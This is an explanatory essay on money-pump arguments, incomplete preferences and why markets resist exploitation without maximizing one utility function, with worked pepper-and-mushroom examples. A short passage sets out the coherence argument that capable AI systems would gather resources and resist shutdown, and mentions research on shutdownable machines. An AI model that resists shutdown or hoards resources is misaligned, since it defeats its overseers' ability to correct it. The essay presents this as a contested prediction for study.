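# Markets that cannot be money-pumped but do not maximize one utility function

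## Preferences, money pumps and the puzzle about markets

An expected-utility maximizer is an agent whose choices fit one utility function, averaged over its probabilities. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable when offered, that leaves the trader with less than it started with. A market of competing traders is very hard to exploit in this way, yet there may be no single utility function that describes what the market as a whole will buy and sell. This is a puzzle because philosophers and economists have long argued that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can be money-pumped. Economists face the problem when they treat a whole economy as one imagined consumer, and AI safety researchers face it when they try to predict how one or many capable machines will behave.

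### Utility and expected utility

Decision theorists start with comparisons in which an agent finds one option at least as good as another. If each option is at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent. If only one is, the agent strictly prefers it. A utility function assigns each option a number so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher number. The numbers need only show the order of the options, so for someone who prefers tea to water, 2 for tea and 1 for water work as well as 900 and 3.

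Choices under risk need more than an order, since the agent has to weigh how good a prize is against how likely it is. The usual remedy is to measure utility with lotteries. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) concerns a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Offer the traveller either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent. Suppose this happens at 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok must have utility 3/4, because

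(3/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 0) = 3/4.

The left-hand side is the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability.

The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If Amsterdam were at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4 and the traveller's choices would be the same. Two people can share the whole ranking, lotteries included, even if one would love Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option. Their preferences alone do not show how many units of one person's utility match a unit of the other's, so nobody can add up two traders' utilities without first choosing a conversion rate.

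In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit this picture. An agent's preferences among lotteries match the expected value of some utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then it finds C at least as good as A.
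- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, it still does so when each becomes one prize in a lottery, provided that the chances and the other prize are the same in both lotteries.

All four can be disputed. Independence fails in a well-known example that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In one version, many people choose a sure $2,400 over a draw from 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. When those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the option with the $2,500 prizes, even though both options changed in the same way.

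The axiom that matters most for markets is Completeness, which requires a person to be able to compare every pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers think a reasonable person need not be able to make this comparison, because rationality governs the judgments people make but doesn't require a judgment about every pair. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that a person could fill in the missing comparisons without breaking the other requirements.

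### Three cups and a penny

Transitivity has a more practical defence, which goes back at least to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson and colleagues. Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and who prefers less sugar when the taste seems the same. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. So the drinker prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, which is a cycle.

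Suppose the drinker holds the one-lump cup and would pay a penny to act on any of these preferences. A seller offers the three-lump cup for the one-lump cup and a penny, and the drinker accepts. The seller then offers the two-lump cup for the three-lump cup and a penny, and the drinker accepts again. Finally, the seller offers the original cup for the two-lump cup and a third penny. The drinker accepts and has the original cup again but is three cents poorer, and the seller can repeat the trades. In Gustafsson's view, the drinker cannot avoid this by refusing on principle to pay for anything, because a strict preference has some margin, so there is some price, perhaps tiny, that the drinker would pay.

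A drinker who knows all three offers in advance can avoid the money pump by reasoning backwards from the last one. Taking the second trade would lead to the third, which would return the original cup at a total cost of three pennies. The drinker therefore prefers to stop after the first trade, with three lumps.

Gustafsson answers by rearranging the offers. The seller first asks for a penny to go away and leave the drinker with the one-lump cup. If the drinker refuses, the seller offers a free swap for two lumps, and if the drinker refuses that, a free swap for three. Accepting any offer ends the dealing. At the last offer, the drinker would take three lumps over one. The second offer is therefore a choice between two lumps and three, and the drinker would take two. So the first offer is a choice between one lump less a penny and two lumps, and the drinker, who prefers one lump to two, pays.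 Refusing every offer would have kept both the cup and the penny, but the drinker's cyclic preferences lead to paying even with foresight.

### Indifferent or unranked

Incomplete preferences depart from the axioms in another way, by leaving some pair of options unranked, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. An unranked pair looks much like a tie, since in both cases the agent prefers neither option. But adding a dollar to one option would break a tie, whereas the agent may still have no preference if the pair is unranked.

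If two envelopes each hold $10, adding a dollar to one will make anybody choose it, so the two were equally good before. Now suppose someone must choose between teaching in a home town and cooking on a ship, and can't say that either life is better. If the teaching job paid a dollar more a year, most people in this position would still be undecided. If the two jobs had been equally good, the extra dollar would have settled the choice, so they were unranked. Gustafsson's definition counts two options as unranked only if neither is preferred and this remains true after some small change for the worse in one of them. Without this difference in how people respond to small changes, the distinction between equal and unranked options would not affect anyone's choices.

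A single choice does not show which case applies, because the person has to take one of the posts. Economists who define preference as whatever a person chooses make Completeness true by definition. Offers to swap are more informative. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *Why Subagents?* (2019), gives the example of an agent that refuses to trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. An indifferent agent would swap back and forth as long as the swaps cost nothing.

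The teacher and the cook also show why unranked pairs can rule out a utility function. Let A be the teaching post, B the same post with the extra dollar, and C the post on the ship. A utility function would have to assign A and C the same number, because different numbers would imply a preference that the person does not have. B and C would need the same number for the same reason. A and B would then have equal numbers, which contradicts the person's preference for B. Preferences are strongly incomplete when, as here, one option is preferred to another and a third is unranked against both.

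### From avoidable losses to a prediction about machines

A coherence argument is an argument that a capable agent must act as an expected-utility maximizer or else suffer avoidable losses. Its general form has three steps:

1. An agent that does not act as an expected-utility maximizer will, in some situations, suffer a loss that it could have avoided.
2. A sufficiently capable agent does not suffer losses that it could have avoided.
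3. So a sufficiently capable agent acts as an expected-utility maximizer.

The coffee drinker with cyclic preferences is the model for the first step. Whether any theorem extends the lesson from cycles to all four axioms is a separate question.

Philosophers and writers on AI use the argument differently. Gustafsson wants to establish what rationality requires, so the seller with the three cups only has to be possible. Writers on AI safety use the argument to predict that advanced systems will behave like expected-utility maximizers, because training, competition or the systems' own attempts to improve themselves will remove habits that waste resources. That prediction depends on how often systems actually meet such a seller, because there is no pressure to remove a flaw that wastes nothing in the situations a system encounters.

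The forecast appeals to people because it seems to require no knowledge of how future systems will work inside. Whatever a maximizer's utility function contains, more resources will usually help it, and a shutdown will usually get in its way. So one could predict, without knowing an advanced system's goals, that it would gather resources and resist shutdown. If the first step is false, this argument fails, and anyone who expects such behaviour needs another reason.

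### What do financial markets maximize?

Financial markets are a natural test of the coherence argument. When a share sells for less on one exchange than on another, traders buy it on the first and sell it on the second until the gap closes, which leaves little free money for an outsider. A market is inexploitable if no series of accepted trades can take goods from it for nothing, and real markets are the standard example of something nearly inexploitable. By the coherence argument, they should therefore be maximizing something. John Wentworth's interest in the subject began with a question that he and David Lorell phrase in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) as "what's the utility function of the world's financial markets?" Either such a function exists and nobody has written it down, or something can be this hard to exploit without maximizing anything.

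Wentworth at first took the second view. In August 2019, in *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth argued that a market has in general no utility function, because the trades it accepts depend on how wealth is spread among the traders, and likened it to a committee whose members each hold a veto. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed in a conversation that Soares wrote up more than a year later, by March 2023, as *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Soares granted that a group can resist money pumps without having a utility function, but argued that competent traders would also want to collect every missed gain. A missed gain is a certain improvement that the group could get through some available set of trades but turns down. By arranging to collect these gains, Soares argued, the traders would come to act as one agent. This convinced Wentworth,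 at least for highly intelligent traders. In June 2023 Wentworth and Lorell reversed the 2019 answer, arguing that the members of such a group have reason to sign contracts that supply the missing rankings. Wentworth's interest had been revived by a contest entry from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who hoped to use incomplete preferences to build machines that let people shut them down. Thornley had already argued, in February 2023, that no theorem shows that capable agents must maximize expected utility. Thornley also objected to the reversal, arguing that an agent that plans ahead can avoid the losses in question and leave its preferences incomplete.

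Soares and Wentworth agree that a market can resist every money pump and still lack a utility function over the goods it holds. They disagree about missed gains, where much depends on how capable the traders are. In the dialogue, Soares accepts that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps. Wentworth, in a comment on the dialogue, remains unsure how far the argument applies to weaker agents. The conclusion might differ between today's stock exchanges and a market of far more capable traders.

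To reach a verdict on a particular group, whether a market, a committee or a team of programs, one can ask:

- Which trades does the group accept and which does it refuse, and does the answer change with who owns what inside it?
- Could an outsider take goods from the group for nothing, through trades that it accepts one by one?
- Are the members expected-utility maximizers themselves, and if not, does the group inherit their weaknesses?
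- Does any single utility function fit all the group's choices?
- Does the group turn down sets of trades that would leave it better off for certain?
- If it does, could the members agree on a contract to collect those gains, choose a joint goal, and hold one another to it?
- Could they collect the same gains just by planning ahead, with some options still unranked?

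## Writing down what a market prefers

To describe what a market prefers, we first have to specify its options. An outsider who deals with a market sees only what goes in and what comes out, so the obvious options are total holdings, meaning the amount of each good the market owns, regardless of who in it owns them. The traders care who owns what, so for them the options are allocations, which list what each person in the market owns. This choice can determine whether the market's preferences are consistent. For example, two people with ordinary tastes can form a market whose preferences contradict each other over total holdings but not over allocations.

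### One offer, two answers

Suppose the whole market is Alice and Bob, who own peppers and mushrooms. For someone with p peppers and m mushrooms,

- Alice's utility is (2/3) ln p + (1/3) ln m;
- Bob's utility is (1/3) ln p + (2/3) ln m.

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which grows more slowly as its input increases, so one more pepper matters less to someone who already has plenty. Alice gives more weight to peppers and Bob to mushrooms.

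What a mushroom is worth to each of them depends on what they already have. The slope of ln p is 1/p, so extra peppers raise Alice's utility at a rate of 2/(3p) per pepper, and extra mushrooms raise it at 1/(3m) per mushroom. Dividing the second rate by the first, a mushroom is worth p/(2m) peppers to Alice. The same steps give 2p/m peppers for Bob. While these two figures differ, Alice and Bob can both gain by trading with each other, and they stop when the figures agree. Here are two places where they could stop:

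| | Alice holds | Bob holds | Total holdings | Price of a mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 80 peppers, 60 mushrooms | 10 peppers, 30 mushrooms | 90 of each | 2/3 of a pepper |
| State 2 | 30 peppers, 10 mushrooms | 60 peppers, 80 mushrooms | 90 of each | 1.5 peppers |

In state 1, Alice's figure is 80/120 and Bob's is 20/30, both equal to 2/3. In state 2, Alice's is 30/20 and Bob's is 120/80, both equal to 1.5.

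Now an outsider offers one pepper for one mushroom. In state 1 a mushroom is worth less than a pepper to both traders, so either would accept. In state 2 it is worth more than a pepper to both, so both refuse. Sharing the swap between them would not make it acceptable, because at the going price it would reduce the total value of their goods by half a pepper. At least one trader would end up with a bundle worth less than their present one, and would be worse off because each already holds the best bundle their wealth can buy. The market refuses the reverse offer, one mushroom for one pepper, in state 1 and accepts it in state 2.

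The difference comes from how wealth is distributed, not from the total holdings, which were the same both times. At the going price, Alice owns four-fifths of the market's wealth in state 1, and Bob owns four-fifths of it in state 2. The richer trader's tastes have more influence on the price.

A utility function over totals fails even if we suppose that the market is indifferent between 90 of each good and the totals after the swap. In state 1 the market would give up a mushroom for as little as 0.9 of a pepper, and in state 2 it would refuse even 1.4 peppers for one. The function would therefore have to put 90.9 peppers and 89 mushrooms at least as high as 90 of each, and 90 of each at least as high as 91.4 peppers and 89 mushrooms. Half a pepper more would then be no improvement, although both traders like peppers.

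The example adapts one from Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. The original uses a wrong derivative, ln(10)/p instead of 1/(p ln 10), so the holdings it gives Alice and Bob are not an equilibrium.

Economists knew about the underlying problem long before. An indifference curve joins all the bundles of goods that give one person the same utility, and a community indifference curve is supposed to do the same for a society's total goods. On the website Econlib, the economist Pierre Lemieux gives the example of a society that is as well off with 40 million flat screens and 240 million turkeys as with 30 million screens and 400 million turkeys. In *Social Indifference Curves*, Samuelson (1956) proved that such curves do not exist in general. As Lemieux explains the proof, society's utility must depend partly on who gets what, so calling two totals equally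 good requires an assumption about how people share them. Trade economists still draw the curves. A well-known textbook by Paul Krugman and two co-authors justifies them in a footnote by assuming either that everyone has the same tastes or that the government keeps redistributing income according to its own view of social welfare.

### Hidden state and path dependence

The distribution of wealth is a hidden state here, because it affects what the market prefers but does not appear in the market's total holdings. An outsider could guess which trader was rich from the price of mushrooms, but the totals don't include that price either.

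The market's choices depend on its history because events change who is rich. Suppose Alice starts with 30 peppers and 10 mushrooms, and Bob with 10 peppers and 30 mushrooms. Before they can trade, a cart arrives with 50 of each. The market is in state 1 if the cart belongs to Alice and state 2 if it belongs to Bob. The market now owns 90 of each in either state, but whether it will trade a mushroom for a stranger's pepper depends on who owned the cart. This dependence on how the group reached its current total holdings is called path dependence.

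Wentworth's 2019 essay describes a general way to remove path dependence, using a traveller as the example. The traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences conflict if New York counts as one option, but not if "New York, having come from Washington" and "New York, having come from Philadelphia" count as separate options. One can always split options like this until no choice depends on the past.

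That power calls for caution, because if every history counted as a new option, no two choices could ever conflict, and calling an agent consistent would mean nothing. The split therefore needs an independent reason. A market has a good one, since Alice and Bob care about what they own.

### Counting who owns what

Soares proposes this split in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, arguing that traders with preferences over goods need not combine into an agent with preferences over total goods. For Soares, the natural guess is an agent with preferences over who gets which goods. Such an agent can value a pepper for Alice differently from a pepper for Bob.

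The reversal disappears under this description. If Alice takes the outsider's offer in state 1, she goes from 80 peppers and 60 mushrooms to 81 and 59, while Bob keeps 10 and 30. In state 2, the same offer would take her from 30 and 10 to 31 and 9, while Bob kept 60 and 80. The two moves involve four different allocations, so the market can consistently accept one and reject the other.

The market does not rank some pairs of allocations, though. Alice's utility is about 4.29 in state 1 and 3.03 in state 2, while Bob's is about 3.03 in state 1 and 4.29 in state 2. So Alice would never agree to move from state 1 to state 2, and Bob would never agree to move back. Adding up their utilities would not rank the two states without welfare weights, which specify how much each trader's utility counts.

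The two allocations are also not equally good. If Alice had one more pepper in state 1, the result would be better than state 1, since Alice gains and Bob loses nothing, but Bob would still refuse to leave state 2 for it. The market's preferences are therefore strongly incomplete, and no utility function fits them, just as none fitted the choice between teaching and cooking.

In a discussion under the 2019 essay, a reader asked Wentworth why a model should treat wealth as internal when a larger model could include it. Wentworth replied that wealth counts as internal because the market cannot choose how it is distributed, even though an observer can see much of the distribution. Traders will accept or refuse goods that an outsider offers, but they will not vote to move wealth from one of them to another, and a market in which they did would no longer be working as a market. On this view, total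 holdings are a fair description of what outsiders can buy and sell, but predicting which trades the market will accept requires knowing how those holdings are allocated among the traders.

### A committee in which everyone has a veto

The pattern in Alice and Bob's choices comes from the veto rule, under which the group accepts a change only if it makes no member worse off. A market follows this rule without meetings or votes, because nobody has to part with their own goods, and traders who care only about their own baskets don't object when somebody else's changes.

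Wentworth's pizza example has four options: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and both toppings. The agent prefers any topping to plain cheese and both toppings to either alone, but leaves pepperoni and mushroom unranked. A committee of two behaves this way if one member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms.

| Pizza | Pepperoni lover's utility | Mushroom lover's utility |
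|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Adding pepperoni, mushroom or both to a cheese pizza hurts neither member, and neither does adding the missing topping to a pepperoni or mushroom pizza. Swapping between pepperoni and mushroom always takes a point from one member, who vetoes the swap.

Assigning one number to each pizza cannot represent the agent's preferences exactly. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 for cheese, pepperoni, mushroom and both toppings are consistent with every preference the agent has, but an agent that followed them would also swap pepperoni for mushroom, which this agent would not do. Giving the two single-topping pizzas equal numbers would wrongly represent the agent as indifferent between them.

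Wentworth's general claim is that a committee with a veto for every member can represent any preferences over a finite list of options, as long as they contain no cycle. One way to build the committee is this:

1. Draw an arrow from each option to every option that the agent prefers to it. With no cycles, it is possible to arrange the options in a line so that every arrow points forward. An option's place in the line can serve as its utility for one member.
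2. Pick an unranked pair, X and Y. There is a line with X ahead of Y and another with Y ahead of X. To get either, add an arrow between X and Y in the desired direction and arrange the options again. The new arrow cannot close a loop, because a loop would need a chain of arrows already running the other way, and then the pair would have had a ranking.
3. Do this for every unranked pair, and appoint a member for each line.

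Every member now shares all of the agent's preferences. At least two members disagree about each unranked pair, so some member blocks a swap in either direction.

Economists developed the mathematics before the essay was written. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (Aryal, 2025) traces a line of work that replaces the single utility function with a family of functions and counts one option as at least as good as another only when every function in the family agrees. Different families can produce the same choices. Suppose one person ranks the pizzas, from worst to best, as cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both, and another person switches pepperoni and mushroom. Together they would make the same choices as the two topping lovers, so we can't tell from a record of accepted and refused swaps which functions are in the family. Aryal avoids having to pick a family by taking every utility function that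 respects the agent's preferences, and proves that for finitely many options, requiring all these functions to agree recovers exactly the original preferences.

Wentworth's argument covers choices without risk, and the essay left the extension to uncertainty as a conjecture. Economists already had a similar result for lotteries with known chances. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok showed that an agent who keeps the other standard axioms but leaves some lotteries unranked behaves like a set of expected-utility maximizers who must all agree. They proved this for a wide class of prizes, including any finite list. A market is harder because its traders may also disagree about the chances.

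Readers of the essay doubted how much the committee members contribute to the result. One worked through further examples and concluded that the result depends entirely on the requirement of unanimity. Under other rules, a group of consistent members can produce almost any pattern of choices. For example, three people who rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A by majority vote, which is a cycle. Wentworth agreed that the result depends mostly on how the members interact, but replied that groups that look nothing like a unanimous committee, including markets, can still behave like one. Anyone using the result therefore needs to check the group's decision rule first, because the result does not apply to a board that decides by majority or to a firm whose owner can overrule everyone.

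Another reader worried that the argument gives no reason to think that the members are real. People who describe a human mind as a collection of smaller agents are usually making a claim about how the mind works, and a gap in someone's preferences is weak evidence for that claim. Wentworth replied with the conjecture that evolution will seldom produce this kind of behaviour without the smaller agents, because a mind built from them can change a little at a time without falling into wasteful cycles. The worry doesn't apply to a market, because we can observe its traders directly.

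### How many members it takes

The order dimension of a set of preferences is the smallest number of members needed to represent it. The mathematicians Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller introduced the concept in 1941. If the dimension is 1, a single ranking represents the preferences and there are no unranked pairs. The preferences over the four pizzas have dimension 2.

Adding toppings raises the number of utility functions needed. Candeal (2024), in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, gives an abstract example in which two functions are not enough to represent preferences over six options. The options can be pictured as pizzas made from three toppings (pepperoni, mushroom and olives), with three pizzas that have one topping and three that have two. The agent prefers a two-topping pizza to a pizza with either of those toppings alone, but cannot rank it against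 a pizza with only the missing topping.

Olives alone and pepperoni with mushroom are unranked, so some member must rank olives alone higher. Likewise, some member must rank mushroom alone above pepperoni with olives. These must be different members. Everyone ranks pepperoni with mushroom above mushroom alone, and pepperoni with olives above olives alone. A member who held both of the other rankings too would rank olives alone above pepperoni with mushroom, then mushroom alone, then pepperoni with olives, then olives alone again, which is a cycle. The same argument applies to any two of the three unranked pairs, so each pair needs its own member and the dimension is 3.

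The argument works for three or more toppings, and it also works for markets if we replace the toppings with traders, each of whom either has or lacks one extra pepper. Only Carol would object if she lost hers, and the same is true of every other trader, so no smaller committee can represent them all. If traders care only about their own holdings, the market's order dimension is therefore the number of traders.

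A finite committee may not be able to represent preferences over infinitely many options. Candeal proves this for an endless list that follows the same pattern as the pizzas, although an infinite committee can still represent it. When goods come in continuous amounts, even a complete ranking of all bundles may not match any utility function. One example is the ranking of someone who puts any increase in peppers, however small, ahead of any number of mushrooms.

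A reader of Wentworth's essay pointed out that even a finite committee may be absurdly large. The number of possible states of the world grows exponentially with the number of atoms, so its logarithm grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. If order dimension grew faster than that logarithm, the committee would need more members than there are atoms. The reader then looked up the result for random preferences, which mathematicians generate by linking each pair of options with a fixed probability and adding every preference implied by a chain of links. For these, the dimension grows only as the square root of the logarithm. The committee would then have about as many members as the square root of the number of atoms, which is fewer than the number of atoms but still far too many for a useful model of a person.

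The reader called this calculation rough, and a second reader replied that real preferences are nothing like random ones. They tend to depend on a few values. An agent that cares about saving lives and about beauty, and will not trade one for the other, may leave any number of pairs unranked, but a committee of two can still represent its preferences. The size of the committee is a serious objection when someone infers the committee from behaviour alone. It is a much weaker objection for a market, where the number of traders limits the committee's size from the start.

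### One trade, several outcomes

The committee picture also leaves some choices open. A reader asked what the pizza agent does when it has no pizza and someone offers it either pepperoni or mushroom. The agent can no longer resolve the choice by keeping what it has. Wentworth accepted that the outcome depends on details of the agent that its preferences leave out.

Even an ordinary trade can have many possible outcomes in a market. In Wentworth's example, someone offers $5,000 for five Apple shares. The shares could come from any combination of the people who hold them, and the sellers could divide the money in many ways. Economists call the set of possible outcomes the contract curve. If everyone trades at the same price, usually only one division is possible, but prices in real markets are only approximately uniform. The actual division depends on who posts offers, who trades quickly, and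 how the exchange matches orders.

The pepper market shows why the division matters later. In state 1, both traders want to swap a mushroom for the outsider's pepper, and the veto rule allows either trade. If Alice trades, she holds 81 peppers and 59 mushrooms, and Bob still has 10 and 30. If Bob trades, he has 11 and 29, and Alice still has 80 and 60. Alice prefers the first result and Bob the second, so the market does not rank them. The totals are the same either way, 91 peppers and 89 mushrooms.

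After Alice and Bob trade with each other again, the price of a mushroom settles at about 0.682 peppers if Alice got the deal and about 0.685 if Bob did. A stranger who then offers to buy a small amount of mushroom at a price between those two will succeed only if Alice got the deal. The two cases have the same starting allocation and the same original offer, and differ only in who answered first.

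## Testing whether a market can be money-pumped

An outsider has money-pumped a market if a series of trades that the market accepted leaves it with less of some good and no more of any other. This definition concerns total holdings, so an outsider can pump a market even when every trader is happy with their own deals. Four conditions together make a market inexploitable:

- Every trader always wants more of each good.
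- Every trader has transitive preferences over what they own.
- The market follows the veto rule, so it accepts a trade only if every trader finds the result at least as good as what they had.
- The starting allocation is Pareto efficient, so no reshuffling of the market's goods would make one trader better off without making another worse off.

### Handing back the missing goods

Suppose that all four conditions hold and that some series of accepted trades shrinks the market's total holdings anyway. This leads to a contradiction:

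1. After each trade, every trader has a bundle that they find at least as good as the one before. Because preferences are transitive, everyone finds their final bundle at least as good as their first.
2. Now give Alice a fresh copy of the goods that the market lost. She always wants more, so she prefers what she now has to what she started with, and nobody else is worse off than at the start.
3. The market's total holdings are again exactly what they were at the start. The traders could therefore have reached this allocation by passing goods among themselves, with no outsider involved.
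4. The starting allocation was then not Pareto efficient, which contradicts the last condition.

*Why Subagents?* points out that the traders may need to trade with one another before an outside offer suits them all. The proof allows this because the offer and the accompanying internal trades can count as a single trade.

The proof doesn't require the market to have a utility function, so Alice and Bob's pepper market is safe from money pumps even though it reverses its choices when wealth moves. In state 1, where Alice is rich, an outsider can buy a mushroom for 0.7 of a pepper. In state 2, where Bob is rich, the outsider could sell it back for 1.4 peppers. Doing both would earn the outsider a profit of 0.7 of a pepper, but the market would move from state 1 to state 2 only if Alice gave Bob 50 peppers and 50 mushrooms, which she would refuse to do.

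The result can fail without the other conditions. Traders who saw no value in peppers would let an outsider take theirs for free. A trader with cyclic preferences could lose money as the coffee drinker did. A trader with incomplete preferences might accept a swap that they cannot rank against what they have, which the veto rule as stated here forbids.

The veto rule matters just as much. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol have three apples each and decide by majority vote. An outsider proposes to take three apples from Carol, give one each to Alice and Bob, and keep the third. Alice and Bob vote in favor. The outsider then proposes the same thing at Alice's expense, and then at Bob's, and each proposal passes by two votes to one. The three members end up with two apples each, and the outsider has three. Each member is consistent and the starting allocation was efficient, but their voting rule let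 an outsider take a third of their apples.

### Two dollars for moving an apple

To see why the efficient start matters, suppose Bob values his apple at 90 cents and Alice would pay up to $3.10 for it. An outsider buys the apple from Bob for $1, sells it to Alice for $3, and keeps $2. Each trader gains ten cents of value. The market has as many apples as before and $2 less, so the outsider has money-pumped it.

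Alice and Bob could have prevented this by trading with each other. At a price of $2, each would have gained $1.10 and all the money would have stayed in the market. Once Alice owns the apple, no such opportunity remains, because she values it more than Bob does.

Unlike the coffee drinker's money pump, this one works only once, because the apple changes hands only once. An outsider could take at most $2.20 from Alice and Bob, which is the total gain they missed by not trading with each other.

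It also matters who counts as an outsider. If the go-between belongs to the market, the $2 has moved from one member to another. Professional arbitrageurs, who exploit price gaps, trade on the same exchanges as everyone else, so anyone who calls their profits a loss to "the market" has to say which traders the market includes.

### Selling both sides of a bet

Differences in belief create the same kind of gap. Alice thinks there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and Bob thinks there is a 30% chance. An outsider offers Alice a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and offers Bob a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't, for 60 cents each. Each expects their ticket to pay 70 cents on average, so both buy. The outsider collects $1.20, pays out $1 whether or not it rains, and keeps 20 cents.

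Here too, Alice and Bob can close the gap by trading first. Suppose each has $100, and each one's utility is the logarithm of their money. They bet with each other at even odds until Alice will have $140 if it rains and $60 if it stays dry, and Bob will have the reverse. An extra dollar in the rain now adds 0.7/140 = 0.005 to Alice's expected utility, and an extra dollar in dry weather adds 0.3/60 = 0.005. These are equal, so she will pay at most 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and the same for one that pays $1 if it stays dry. The same is true of Bob, so an outsider who sells one ticket on each outcome can no longer collect more than the $1 they will have to pay out.

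Alice and Bob now agree on the price of a ticket, though they disagree about the weather as much as before. If we count "a dollar if it rains" and "a dollar if it stays dry" as different goods, their new allocation is Pareto efficient, and the earlier proof applies to bets as well as apples.

### Purchases that look like a money pump

Economists often can't see which offers a buyer would accept, but they have records of prices and purchases. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026) uses such records to calculate how much money an arbitrageur could make from a buyer. In its example, a buyer takes one unit of the first good and two of the second when the prices are $1 and $2. Later the prices are $2 and $1, and the buyer takes two units of the first good and one of the second. The buyer spends $5 each time, although the other bundle would have cost $4.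 An arbitrageur who already holds the first bundle could sell it to the buyer at the first prices and buy the second bundle, then sell that to the buyer at the later prices and buy the first bundle again. She would receive $10, spend $8, and end up with the stock she started with.

In general, let x(t) be the bundle that the buyer takes at date t, when prices are p(t), and let y(t) be the bundle that the arbitrageur buys on that date. Her bundles are the same as the buyer's but in a different order. Her profit is the sum over all dates of

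p(t) · x(t) − p(t) · y(t),

where the dot means that we multiply each quantity by its price and add up the results. The total money pump is the largest profit that any reordering would give.

A market of consistent traders can produce records with a positive total. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same tastes as before, so Alice spends two-thirds of her money on peppers and Bob spends two-thirds of his on mushrooms. Bob has most of the money on Monday, and Alice has most of it on Tuesday.

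| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | pepper $4, mushroom $5 | pepper $5, mushroom $4 |
| Alice buys | 10 peppers, 4 mushrooms ($60) | 32 peppers, 20 mushrooms ($240) |
| Bob buys | 20 peppers, 32 mushrooms ($240) | 4 peppers, 10 mushrooms ($60) |
| Together | 30 peppers, 36 mushrooms ($300) | 36 peppers, 30 mushrooms ($300) |

Tuesday's total would have cost $294 at Monday's prices, and Monday's total would have cost $294 at Tuesday's prices, so the total money pump is $12. If a single buyer had made these purchases, they would seem to prefer Monday's bundle to Tuesday's on Monday and Tuesday's to Monday's on Tuesday, even though the bundle they passed up was cheaper each day. No utility function that rises with each good could explain both choices. But Alice's choices are consistent, and so are Bob's. Alice, for example, could have afforded her Monday bundle on Tuesday, but not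 her Tuesday bundle on Monday.

The $12 that the arbitrageur in the story makes is money that people could have saved by buying the same bundles in a different order. They lose no goods, because she sells them what they would have bought anyway, at the prices they would have paid anyway. But Alice and Bob could not both have been as well off that day if they had saved this money. However they divided a total worth only $294, at least one of them would have had a cheaper bundle than the one they chose, and been worse off.

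The measure is also stricter than an ordinary consistency test. Lanier and colleagues explain that it is zero exactly when the records fit a buyer who maximizes the value of the goods minus the money spent. Such a buyer's purchases depend on prices but not on income. Alice's income changes between the two days, and her records alone show a money pump of $6, as do Bob's. A positive figure may therefore reflect only a change in income.

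Suppose an outsider tries to use these records to pump the market by selling mushrooms for peppers at Monday's prices and buying them back at Tuesday's. The prices will not shift unless wealth moves, and Bob will not give Alice $180 to make that happen. If the outsider provides the money instead and leaves Bob's $240 alone, Alice needs a gift of $900 to hold four-fifths of the market's money, far more than the few dollars the trades would earn.

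Sometimes wealth shifts without the outsider's help, perhaps because Bob gets paid on Mondays and Alice on Tuesdays. An outsider with a storeroom can then profit from the price gap between the two days, which Alice and Bob could narrow by lending to each other and storing food themselves. To apply the proof over time, we have to count a mushroom on Monday and a mushroom on Tuesday as different goods and ask whether the traders began with an efficient allocation of both.

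### Accurate prices and zero profits

The efficient-market hypothesis is a different claim. It holds that prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can use that information to earn more than a normal return for the risk they take. A market can satisfy this almost perfectly and still be open to a pump. If a ticket with a 50% chance of paying $1 sells for 49 cents on one exchange and 51 cents on another, both prices are within a cent of the ticket's expected value, but an outsider can make a sure 2 cents by buying on the first and selling on the second. Conversely, if everyone wrongly believes that rain is 70% likely, tickets will sell for 70 cents on rain and 30 cents on dry weather. A better forecaster can expect to profit from those prices but isn't guaranteed to.

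Polymarket, a large online prediction market, sells tickets of this kind on elections, sports and other events. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) compares what buyers paid for tickets in 588 million trades there with what the tickets eventually paid out. Tickets that cost less than 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, while those that cost 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents. The evidence for a bias against cheap tickets is mixed. The range of statistical error for the first figure includes zero, and cheap tickets gained 4.1% on average when tickets were grouped by event and each event was weighted equally. Even a firmly established bias would not be a money pump, because someone who sells a ticket for 8 cents loses 92 cents if the unlikely outcome happens.

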